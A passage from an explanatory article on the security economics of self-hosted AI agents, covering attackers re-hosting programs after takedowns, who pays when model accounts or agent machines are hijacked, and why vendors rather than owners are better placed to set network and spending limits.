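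Takedowns may also stop attackers only briefly. GitLab removed the Ray attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they were distributing their programs through GitHub. GitHub removed their collection there a week later, and the attackers created a new one the same day. An agent on a home computer also has no cloud provider watching it.

### Who pays when the limits are missing

When a model account is stolen, its owner usually gets the bill first. Some providers may waive the charges, as Anthropic did after the 2026 cookie thefts, but customers can't count on that. If a hijacked machine is used to mine cryptocurrency, the customer renting it pays for the mining. If the agent is on an office network, the employer pays to investigate and rebuild every computer it may have reached.

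A traffic flood, a scraping campaign or a phishing message mainly harms people who never chose to use an agent. The owner's main risk is that the provider suspends the machine, or that investigators trace the attack to the owner's address. Owners therefore have little reason to restrict traffic that doesn't threaten their own data, especially if the restriction sometimes interrupts the agent's work.

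Vendors and cloud providers are better placed to set these limits, because their defaults also apply to careless users. Blocking private networks and setting a modest spending cap would inconvenience few people. Strict egress rules are harder to impose on everyone, since customers buy many of these agents to use the open web.
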